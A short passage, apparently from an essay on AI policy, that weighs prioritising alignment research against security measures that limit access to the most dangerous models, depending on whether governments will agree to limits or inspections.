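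The case for putting alignment research first is strongest if governments will keep rejecting limits, or if a crisis would frighten them into accepting inspectors at once, because new devices would not change the outcome in either case. It also requires that researchers can make AI safe enough in the time competition allows. Someone who doubts that they can, and also doubts that governments will reach an agreement, has more reason to choose security, which can at least limit how many people obtain the most dangerous models.
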